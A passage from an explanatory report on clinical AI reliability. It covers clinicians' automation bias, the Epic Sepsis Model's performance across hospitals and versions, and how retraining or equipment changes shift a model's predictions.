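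Plausible explanations can make clinicians less likely to catch a wrong output. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) describes how clinicians become more alert when a case feels wrong, and then slow down or ask a colleague. A confident, fluent answer can remove that feeling without resolving the question. A colleague might have shown doubt or asked a follow-up question, but a chatbot rarely challenges the doctor's thinking. This argument draws on earlier research on clinicians' reasoning and was not tested in an experiment. Spitzer's results are partly consistent with it. When GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, radiologists accepted it 91% of the time if the step-by-step reasoning was sound and 94% of the time if it contained errors. The errors did not make them less likely to accept the diagnosis, though some of them will have reached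 it on their own.

Of the mechanisms, time pressure has the least direct evidence. MedPath's copy of the registration for Qazi's trial lists time constraints and fatigue among the likely causes of automation bias, but all the physicians had the same 75 minutes, so the trial could not compare different time limits. In the Spanish study, the assistant seemed to help less when a doctor had completed more consultations in the previous two hours, though this could be chance. Consultations with the assistant also took about 11% longer, so even a helpful tool can add work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to an algorithm more often when its output was harder to verify. That agrees with what Lebovitz and colleagues saw among busy radiologists.

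### Whether experience, training or warnings help

Experienced clinicians catch more wrong outputs, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

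| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. These falls in accuracy somewhat exaggerate the harm of wrong suggestions, because the higher figures include the help of correct ones. The experiment opened with a run of correct suggestions, which makes it especially relevant to clinicians who learn when to trust a system by using it. The run gave the radiologists good evidence that the product was reliable, and this made the later errors harder to catch.

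Experience with AI may matter separately from medical experience. In Jabbour's 2025 experiment, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 9 points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before and by 12 points among those who had not. When the system hid its wrong predictions, the experienced users returned to their baseline accuracy, while the others recovered only 3 points. The researchers did not test these differences statistically, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so familiarity with AI may not explain the differences. Almost all of these experiments used a fixed model or a fixed set of answers. Clinicians had trouble catching errors even when what they had learned about the tool stayed accurate. That knowledge could go out of date in experiments where researchers update the model partway through.

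All the physicians in Qazi's trial had taken the AI training course. The trial therefore shows that trained physicians still follow wrong advice, but not whether untrained physicians would have followed it more often. Having taken a course is also weak evidence that a clinician can judge an AI system's output, and Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, found no validated test of that ability.

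The evidence is stronger for warnings about a particular case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a later trial by Qazi's group, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Some of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

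The trial tested the cues together, so its results don't show which of them worked. The traffic light is more likely to have helped, because a general accuracy figure doesn't identify which of six recommendations is wrong. But the trial may overstate how well the light works. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's text, so there was no particular reason to expect other language models to make the same ones. If several models made the same mistake about a real patient, the light could be green despite the error.

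### Whether clinicians keep the skills to check

Clinicians need medical skills that do not depend on the AI to check its output. Hunton and colleagues point out that clinicians tend to consult a chatbot when a case is at the edge of their knowledge, which is also when they are least able to judge its answer. Regular use could weaken their existing skills further, which researchers call deskilling.

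The best-known evidence is from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

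A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for three months, so other changes could explain some or all of it. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the earlier one, so doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the later period, which is below the earlier rate without it. This kind of AI usually raises detection, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, such as age and sex, but could not rule out others.

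If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have grown used to waiting for the software to mark a spot and searched less carefully when it was off. That may be a better explanation than lost skill, given how short the time was. The habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, perhaps by having doctors work regularly without the software. But it would still make doctors worse at checking the software, because a doctor who waits for the marker is unlikely to notice an adenoma the software missed.

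In November 2026, Hunton and colleagues still described deskilling from language models as possible but not yet established. They also raise the risk of mis-skilling, in which a clinician learns the tool's mistakes and repeats them as her own. Trainees may be most at risk because they have less knowledge to check an answer against. Their supervisors can correct them in familiar cases but may be unsure themselves in difficult ones, where trainees are most likely to have asked a chatbot.

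## The Epic Sepsis Model: one product, different results across hospitals

Clinicians who cannot reliably spot a wrong output can still learn, over months of use, how often a system's alarms are right. But what they learn comes from one hospital's patients and may not hold at another. The Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm built into widely used American hospital software, performed differently at different hospitals running the same model.

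Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are easy to mistake for other illnesses. Epic Systems makes the electronic health record software that 56% of American hospitals and health systems used in 2021. In 2018 it released a model that estimates sepsis risk from those records, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

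### What went in, and what hospitals could find out

The first version is a logistic regression, the same kind of weighted sum that the Pittsburgh researchers used for pneumonia. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) lists demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data among its inputs. The model recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and a high enough score triggers an alert. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and that a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6. Epic fixed the weights, so the model was locked and identical at every hospital.

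A doctor can read a logistic regression if she has its weights, but this model was Epic's commercial property. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that researchers were worried about its opacity. Hospitals had an information sheet, and Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Healthcare Innovation adds that the data came from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic did not name the three systems, so a hospital could not judge how closely their patients resembled its own. It had to run the model and measure the results to find out how the alarm would perform on its wards.

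### The count at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63, far below Epic's figures. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, so its sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it caught) was 33%. It still raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. Only 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

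Even a correct alert adds little if the doctor is already treating the patient. Wong and colleagues found that the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or roughly one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) cites the Michigan result as an example of a model that got worse over time and caught only 7% of sepsis cases. Both readings are mistaken, because the 7% refers to those 183 patients and a study covering a single period of less than a year cannot show a decline.

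A better explanation for the gap between the two AUCs is that Epic and Michigan defined sepsis differently. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), study co-author Karandeep Singh explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh thought Epic's definition was less useful to hospitals and patients, but he did not think its analysis was wrong. A hospital that compared the two AUCs without knowing the definitions differed could easily have blamed its patients or its data for a gap that came partly from the definitions.

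### Alerts that follow the doctor's own suspicion

The timing of the scores matters as well. Kamran and colleagues evaluated the model on 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital between 2018 and 2020. They scored it three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
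| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before a clinician ordered a test or treatment suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered something that suggested they suspected sepsis, such as antibiotics or a blood culture, before the patient met the formal criteria. The model also took antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could push the score up.

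This probably doesn't fully explain the fall. The record contains less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues tested this with a simple model that used no clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Much of the Epic model's fall from 0.62 to 0.47 may therefore be due to the limited information available early in a stay.

The model's dependence on clinicians' orders would still distort what a doctor learns from using the alarm. She may suspect sepsis, order antibiotics, see an alert and later confirm the diagnosis. After a few such cases she may decide that the model recognises sepsis well, although some of its success came from her own judgement. She might then trust it too much when she does not suspect sepsis herself and most needs a warning.

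### The same alarm among different patients

Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance*, compared the first version's results at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. One possible reason is that very ill patients often have a fast pulse or abnormal blood tests even without sepsis, so sepsis stands out less. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill.

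Even if the model separated patients equally well everywhere, its alarms would not be equally trustworthy. Suppose that an alarm has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it stays silent for 90% of patients without sepsis. Two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients:

| | Hospital where 10% have sepsis | Hospital where 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
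| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 80 of 170, or 47% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

The general formula for this share, the positive predictive value (PPV), is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the proportion of patients with the condition. When it falls, fewer patients can trigger correct alarms and slightly more can trigger false ones.

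Doctors who learn how reliable the alarms are at one hospital can be wrong about them at the other, even though the model hasn't changed. Nearly half the alarms at the first hospital are correct. A doctor who trained there and expects the same at the second will overestimate the risk behind each alarm and may give antibiotics to many people who don't need them. A doctor who moves to the first hospital from the second, where six alarms in seven are false, could miss patients who need urgent treatment if he keeps dismissing alarms as he used to.

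Knowing the new hospital's sepsis rate would help clinicians adjust, but not enough. Calculating PPV from that rate assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay constant, and the nine-hospital comparison suggests that they vary too. Where sepsis is common, the model may also be worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, which can cancel out some or all of the gain in PPV.

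### When COVID-19 arrived

The patients at a single hospital can also change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts in four health systems before and after each system's first COVID-19 case, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a typical day rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before that case to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after it.

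Some of this rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had fewer of their healthier patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the rate to only 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The number of alerts also rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by about a third. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

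The model still gave the same score for the same findings. Wong and colleagues did not check which patients had sepsis, so these numbers don't show whether the model had become less accurate. Many of the patients were dangerously ill, and the alerts may have been right about that. But the alerts could still have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to them mainly for bacterial infections, and COVID-19 is viral.

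### An upgrade to the X-ray machines

In one breast screening programme, an AI's results changed after an equipment upgrade, although the women screened stayed much the same. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, tested an AI that reads mammograms (breast X-rays) and picks out women to recall for further tests. They ran it on images from a Scottish screening programme, taken from April 2016 to March 2019. Partway through, the programme had upgraded the software on its X-ray machines. The AI's recall rate was about three times as high after the upgrade, though the AI itself had not changed. For example, a threefold increase would raise recalls from 50 to 150 in every 1,000 women, and most of the additional women would probably not have cancer.

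The remedy was to set a separate recall threshold for each version of the machines' software. With those thresholds, the AI would have recalled 277 of the 303 women whose cancers the programme had found at screening (91%) and 47 of the 138 women whose cancers were found between screening rounds (34%). This suggests that the AI could still tell suspicious images from normal ones, and that the upgrade had mainly raised its scores.

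Radiologists might not notice such a change in the images. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes an upgrade, perhaps the same one, that made a barely visible change to the sharpness of the images. An AI then recalled about four times as many cases. The audit of 498 British mammography machines found seven models in use, each running between two and seven software versions, so two clinics with the same AI could be giving it noticeably different images. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that when researchers connected Google's mammography AI to 12 British screening sites, the live images differed enough from the earlier ones that the AI needed a new threshold.

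The threefold rise occurred because the AI was receiving different pixels. It would still have given an image from before the upgrade the same score. To a radiologist, though, it would look as if someone had altered the AI, because similar women were now getting different results. A hospital can tell the two kinds of change apart by keeping a set of old cases and running them through the model again. If the outputs differ, the model has changed. If they match but the recall rate or accuracy has moved, the cause lies in the patients, the equipment or the way clinicians work.

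Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, a review from an expert group that the British medicines regulator hosted, divide the possible changes more finely. They write X for a model's inputs and y for the outcome it predicts:

- The distribution of inputs, P(X), changes when new software alters the images.
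- The distribution of outcomes, P(y), changes when a disease becomes more common or when hospitals label it differently, as they do with sepsis.
- The relationship between the two, P(y | X), changes when, for instance, new guidelines revise the criteria for a diagnosis, so that the same findings now count as disease.

These categories can overlap. In the two-hospital example, a lower sepsis rate reduces the chance that a patient with a given score has sepsis, so P(y | X) changes along with P(y).

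### A second version, trained at each hospital

In 2022 Epic released a new sepsis model that each hospital can train on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had the first version.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model is trained. Epic decides the type of model and its inputs, which include vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses, medication and nurses' assessments. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, matched these inputs to its own records and trained its copy on about 250,000 patient encounters from early 2023. The model combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. This structure makes it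 harder to interpret than the first version, regardless of commercial secrecy.

Mass General Brigham did not change its copy during the study, so that copy was locked. But a copy trained at another hospital could give the same patient a different score, so local training allows synchronic variation. A doctor who changed hospitals had to relearn how far to trust the first version's scores, and with the second version she also has to relearn which scores to expect.

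The largest evaluation so far is from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each with its own trained copy. To compare them fairly, they found the score at which each copy caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of alarms that are correct |
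|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare (Georgia) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and between 7% and 14% of its alarms were correct. Epic's own tests of the new version gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, this time close to what outsiders measured. Currey and Tarabichi (2025) had earlier also found that the new version did better in one hospital's emergency department, with an AUC of 0.90 compared with 0.77 for the old version.

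But the same score still means different things at different hospitals. A patient who scores 30 is far above the 60% mark at Michigan and below it at Emory. Dutta and colleagues note that the score is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Wong and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from training and how much from the patients, because all four systems had trained their copies of the model.

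The sepsis rate alone would also have misled a doctor at these hospitals. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth. But a smaller share of Michigan's alarms were correct, because its copy of the model raised false alarms for 17% of patients without sepsis, compared with 4% at MetroHealth.

The share of correct alarms can also vary with patients' age within one hospital group. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local training on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. Sepsis was more common in patients over 69 (7.0%) than in those under 34 (0.7%), but only 14% of alarms were correct among the older patients, compared with 23% among the younger ones. The alarm threshold was 25 for everyone, and about a third of the older patients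 without sepsis reached it, compared with fewer than 1% of the younger ones. A doctor who moves from a geriatric ward to a clinic for young adults in the same hospital could therefore misjudge the alarms.

The copy without local training had an overall AUC of 0.86, well within the range of the four locally trained copies. Local training may still help, since the hospitals had different patients and nobody tested both kinds of copy on the same patients. But these studies do not show how much local training contributed to the new version's improvement.

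The model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues compared a single set of scores, from 198,494 encounters, with three definitions in common use. The AUCs were 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. That range is nearly as wide as the one between the four health systems, even though the model and the patients were the same.

### What the better figures mean on a ward

The new version seems to depend less on clinicians' orders. When Wong and colleagues timed its predictions against the clinicians' first sign of suspicion, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. But staff in that study could see the alerts, and the definition of sepsis required them to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could therefore have been counted as correct partly because it prompted those orders. At Mass General Brigham, where clinicians did not see the scores, Dutta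 and colleagues left out predictions after the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. The AUC fell slightly under one definition of sepsis and not at all under the other two. When they left out predictions after the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUC under the definition used to train the model fell from 0.89 to 0.75. That is still much better than the 0.47 that Kamran and colleagues found for the first version, although the hospitals and definitions differ.

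The model gives some patients no useful warning. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count is not yet available, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the sensitivity in the table is higher than the share of all cases that the alarm would catch.

Most of these figures also count each patient once, usually by the highest score before sepsis began, but clinicians receive scores throughout a stay and have to decide each time whether to act. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The share of alerts that were correct fell from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. A doctor who had read that the model was highly accurate might reasonably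 conclude after a week on the ward that it hardly worked, though both impressions could come from the same scores.

When a hospital switched versions, its staff had to relearn the alarm even though they hadn't changed workplaces. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study replaced the first version with the second as the trigger for alerts and changed nothing else about how staff responded. At Michigan, a score of 6 had been enough for an alert in the earlier studies, while the new copy's 60% mark was 14. The new alerts were more accurate, but what nurses and doctors had learned about the old version's mistakes was out of date. The study did not measure how long staff took to adjust.

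## Retraining a diabetes model: the same patients, changed predictions

The figures for Epic's two sepsis models measure how well each version did across thousands of patients, but not how often a new version's prediction for the same patient differs from the old one's. A study of young people with type 1 diabetes measured this by training a model in five successive rounds and checking which predictions changed.

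*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) uses about 11,300 weeks of glucose sensor readings from 496 Americans under 20, most of them children. Its model classifies each patient's week as high or low risk. A week is high risk if it has more than three episodes in which blood glucose stays above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours.

The records came from four datasets. The team divided each into six batches by date and kept all of a patient's weeks in one batch, so an average batch held only about 20 patients. They then compared four strategies:

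- *No retraining.* The first version stays in use.
- *Latest batch.* Each new version learns only from the most recent batch.
- *Random subset.* Each new version learns from a random sample of all past records, about as large as one batch.
- *All past data.* Each new version learns from everything collected so far.

Every version was a logistic regression, which had been the steadiest of four methods in an initial comparison. The team tested each version on the next batch, to mimic how a hospital would use it. They also set aside 10% of patients and ran every version on their records, so that a single patient's predictions could be compared across versions.

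### Measuring a changed prediction

The flip rate is the share of predictions that differ between two successive versions given the same records. Suppose a clinic runs the old and new versions on 200 patient-weeks. The new version moves nine from low to high risk and five from high to low. The flip rate is 14 in 200, or 7%, although the number of high-risk weeks has risen by only four. If seven of the changes correct old mistakes and seven introduce new ones, the two versions are equally accurate. (The compatibility score, by contrast, considers only cases the old version got right.)

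Self-consistency measures how easily a patient's prediction could have come out differently. The researchers draw many random samples from the training records, train a model on each, and calculate how often two of these models give the patient the same prediction. If 90 of 100 models predict "high" and 10 predict "low", two models picked at random agree about 82% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An even split gives about 50%, the lowest possible value. Bilionis and colleagues counted a patient's predictions as unstable if self-consistency fell below 0.75 in any round, which requires a split of roughly 85 to 15 or closer to even.

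A prediction can have low self-consistency even if it never flips. The clinician then sees a steady result, but training the model on slightly different records would have reversed it.

### What retraining did to the predictions

The table gives each strategy's average AUC and overall arbitrariness, which measures how much retrained models disagree. The last four columns show the percentage-point gap between two groups of patients in the share of high-risk weeks that the model caught.

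| Strategy | AUC | Arbitrariness | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Gap by carer's education | Gap by income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.59–0.62 | 0.10–0.11 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Latest batch | 0.60–0.61 | 0.11 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random subset | 0.64–0.65 | 0.09–0.10 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.07–0.08 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

The random subset and the latest batch were about the same size, so the subset's higher AUC probably came from including patients from several periods. Training on all past data did not raise the AUC further, but it made the predictions less arbitrary. A hospital that compared only AUCs would have no reason to prefer training on all past data to training on the random subset.

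Bilionis and colleagues conclude that training on the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups. Their figures support this for age. But for sex, training on the latest batch gave the smallest gap of the four strategies, and the smallest difference in how often the model classified boys and girls as high-risk (16 points, against 18 to 22 for the others). For income and education, it did somewhat worse than the strategies that used older records, but no worse than never retraining.

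Small groups also make such gaps look larger than they are. A gap counts as positive whichever group does better, so chance differences in opposite directions cannot cancel out. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of a model that treats two groups identically, with a true rate of 50% in each. Tests on 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other would show an average gap of 2 percentage points. The diabetes groups were much smaller, so differences of a few points between strategies are weak evidence.

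Between 0% and 7% of predictions flipped from one version to the next. The table below shows the share of patients in each group with unstable predictions, meaning that more than 20% flipped or self-consistency fell below 0.75.

| Group | Unstable by flips | Unstable by self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Older / younger | 4.2% / 1.3% | 11.5% / 9.7% |
| Girls / boys | 5.2% / 4.2% | 12.9% / 9.7% |
| Lower / higher income | 5.4% / 3.6% | 16.9% / 13.2% |
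| Lower / higher carer's education | 5.1% / 4.4% | 9.1% / 8.9% |

The differences are all in the same direction, but several are tiny. If half of the 496 patients were girls, one percentage point would be two or three girls. Income and education also overlap, so those two rows are not independent evidence.

Bilionis and colleagues tried having the model withhold predictions for patients unlike those in its training data. This caught some of the unstable predictions, since in several datasets a substantial share of the patients whose predictions were withheld had unstable ones. But 8.4% of lower-income patients had more than a tenth of their weekly predictions withheld, compared with 5.3% of higher-income patients. They write that boys were affected more than girls, but their table shows the reverse (5.9% of boys and 6.8% of girls).

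All these models were weak, and few clinics would rely on one with an AUC of 0.65. The updates were simulated using old records of one disease, and no clinician saw the predictions. The percentages may therefore be quite different for a model good enough to use. The case for measuring flips is stronger than the case for relying on these percentages, because other researchers have found the same kind of disagreement in much more accurate models.

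### Why equally accurate models disagree

A model's accuracy doesn't show which patients it gets wrong. Two models that are each right about 90 of 100 patients may be wrong about the same ten, or about a different ten each, in which case they disagree about 20 patients. The training records seldom determine which patients a model gets wrong, because many different sets of parameters fit the records about equally well. In the diabetes study, models with nearly the best performance disagreed with one another on roughly 20% to 32% of predictions. Weaker models can disagree more because they make more mistakes.

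In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained networks to read medical images, making 50 copies of each design for each type of image and changing only the random starting values of the final layer. For 998 of the 1,000 copies in the main experiment, they could not show that the copy was less accurate than the best one of its kind. Yet the diagnosis depended on the choice of copy for 1.2% of blood-cell images in the best case and 50% of breast ultrasounds in the worst.

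The 50% figure counts every image on which at least one of the 50 copies disagreed, so two copies chosen at random would disagree much less often. The test also used only 156 ultrasound images, too few to detect fairly large differences in accuracy, and a stricter comparison did find more of them. The blood-cell result is firmer and shows that even networks with about 99% accuracy disagree about some patients. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest running several copies and passing cases to a clinician when the copies disagree. This cannot catch a mistake that all the copies make, as happened with some chest X-rays.

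Retrained models tend to disagree about the patients a doctor is already unsure about. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) retrained several types of model 100 times each on simulated patients. With 5,000 training records, every type averaged 74.0% or 74.1% accuracy. Individual risk estimates still changed between retrainings, mostly for patients at intermediate risk. In neural networks, changing only the random starting values and the order of the records shifted these estimates about as much as drawing new training data did. Logistic regression was steadier, and the usual way of fitting it always produces the same model from the same data. The flips in the diabetes study therefore probably came from changes in the records, and a neural network might have added random flips.

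Such differences matter most when staff can help only the patients at the top of a list. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (2022), Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues trained one network ten times on the same Stanford hospital records to predict emergency admissions. For admissions related to diabetes, the rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.59, where 1 means an identical order, compared with 0.91 for logistic regression. Networks with similar overall accuracy could have given a nurse noticeably different lists of the highest-risk patients to phone.

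An update can also raise average accuracy while making predictions worse for a recognisable group. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated two updates to a model that predicts, three hours after emergency patients arrive, which of them the hospital will admit. One update retrained the model on its old inputs, and the other added laboratory results. Adding laboratory results raised the AUC from 0.77 to 0.80. The 20% of patients ranked most likely to be admitted then included 38.4% of those later admitted, up from 35.9%. But this top 20% included only 4.2% of the admitted patients who had no laboratory results yet, compared with 18.8% after plain retraining. A second hospital's records gave almost the same result.

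The model had learned that doctors test sicker patients sooner, so an untested patient is probably less ill. This is true on average, and the risk estimates for untested patients were better calibrated than before. But a doctor using the list would see some seriously ill patients drop off it even though nothing about them had changed. Siddappa and colleagues largely solved the problem by reserving the same share of places for untested patients as they had held after plain retraining. The list then included 18.7% of the untested patients who were later admitted, and 38.1% of all admitted patients.

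Clinicians are unlikely to notice these changes from the accuracy figures that come with a new version. A doctor normally sees only one version's output for a patient. She would need the old version's output to know that the prediction had flipped, and the outcomes of many patients with flipped predictions to know whether the flips were improvements.

### Forgetting earlier patients

Retraining can also make a model worse at something it used to do well. If the new training records cover only recent patients, retraining can move the parameters away from values that worked for earlier ones. For example, if a diabetes clinic treats mostly teenagers for a year and updates its model on their data alone, the model's predictions for toddlers may get worse because they depend on the same parameters. The new records would not reveal the problem because they include no toddlers. Researchers call a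 severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

The latest-batch results in the diabetes study are consistent with a loss of this kind, but the study did not rule out other causes. Patients from a single period may have been too alike to train a good model.

Developers can limit forgetting by mixing older records into each round of training or by freezing some of the parameters. But older records may reflect treatments doctors no longer use, and frozen parameters cannot adapt to new patients. Researchers call this a trade-off between plasticity (learning from new data) and stability (keeping what the model learned before).

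It is hard to tell from ordinary test results how well a model is managing this trade-off, because the test patients usually change along with the model. A better score may mean only that the new patients are easier to diagnose. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, propose three measures that separate the two. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, though the paper does not represent its policy. Write S(model, data) for a model's score, such as its AUC, on a set of test patients:

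- learning = S(new model, new data) − S(old model, new data)
- potential = S(old model, old data) − S(old model, new data)
- retention = the new model's average score on all earlier test sets, with recent sets counting more

Learning is how much the update itself improves performance on current patients. Potential is how far the old model's score falls on the new patients, which is roughly how much there is to regain. Burgon and colleagues weighted retention so that each step back in time counts about 61% as much as the step after it.

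For example, a model might have these AUCs:

| | Earlier patients | Current patients |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| New version | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The new version scores 0.78 on current patients, where the old one would have scored only 0.70, so learning is 0.08. The ordinary score, which tests each version on the patients of its own time, still fell from 0.80 to 0.78. That change always equals learning minus potential, here 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02, where potential is the old version's drop from 0.80 on earlier patients to 0.70 on current ones. Retention, the new version's score on earlier patients, is 0.72, so the update has made the model worse at diagnosing them. This matters if the hospital still sees such patients.

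Burgon and colleagues tried the measures on a network that classified chest X-rays. They trained a first version and four updates, each on 1,050 patients, while changing the mix of image sources and X-ray types. They repeated each experiment 25 times.

When one population gradually replaced another, learning stayed close to potential, and performance and retention stayed fairly stable. The team then repeated the test with everything frozen except the network's last layer. The network kept its old abilities, with retention again stable, but it failed to adapt. Learning never reached potential, and performance slowly declined.

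In the third experiment the patients changed faster, across three populations. Potential and learning rose sharply each time a new population appeared. The ordinary score was highest at the second update, when potential was lowest, which suggests that easier test patients explained much of the high score. At the third update the ordinary score fell while retention rose, so the drop did not mean the network had lost earlier knowledge.

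These were simulations with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. Each new dataset also kept some of the previous one's patients, which makes forgetting less likely. The measures are averages, so a new version could match the old one's AUC on earlier patients and still give many of them different results. A hospital would also need to track how many patients' predictions flip.

### When a model learns from its own effects

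Learning, potential and retention all depend on the outcomes in patients' records. When clinicians act on a model's alerts, they can change those outcomes.

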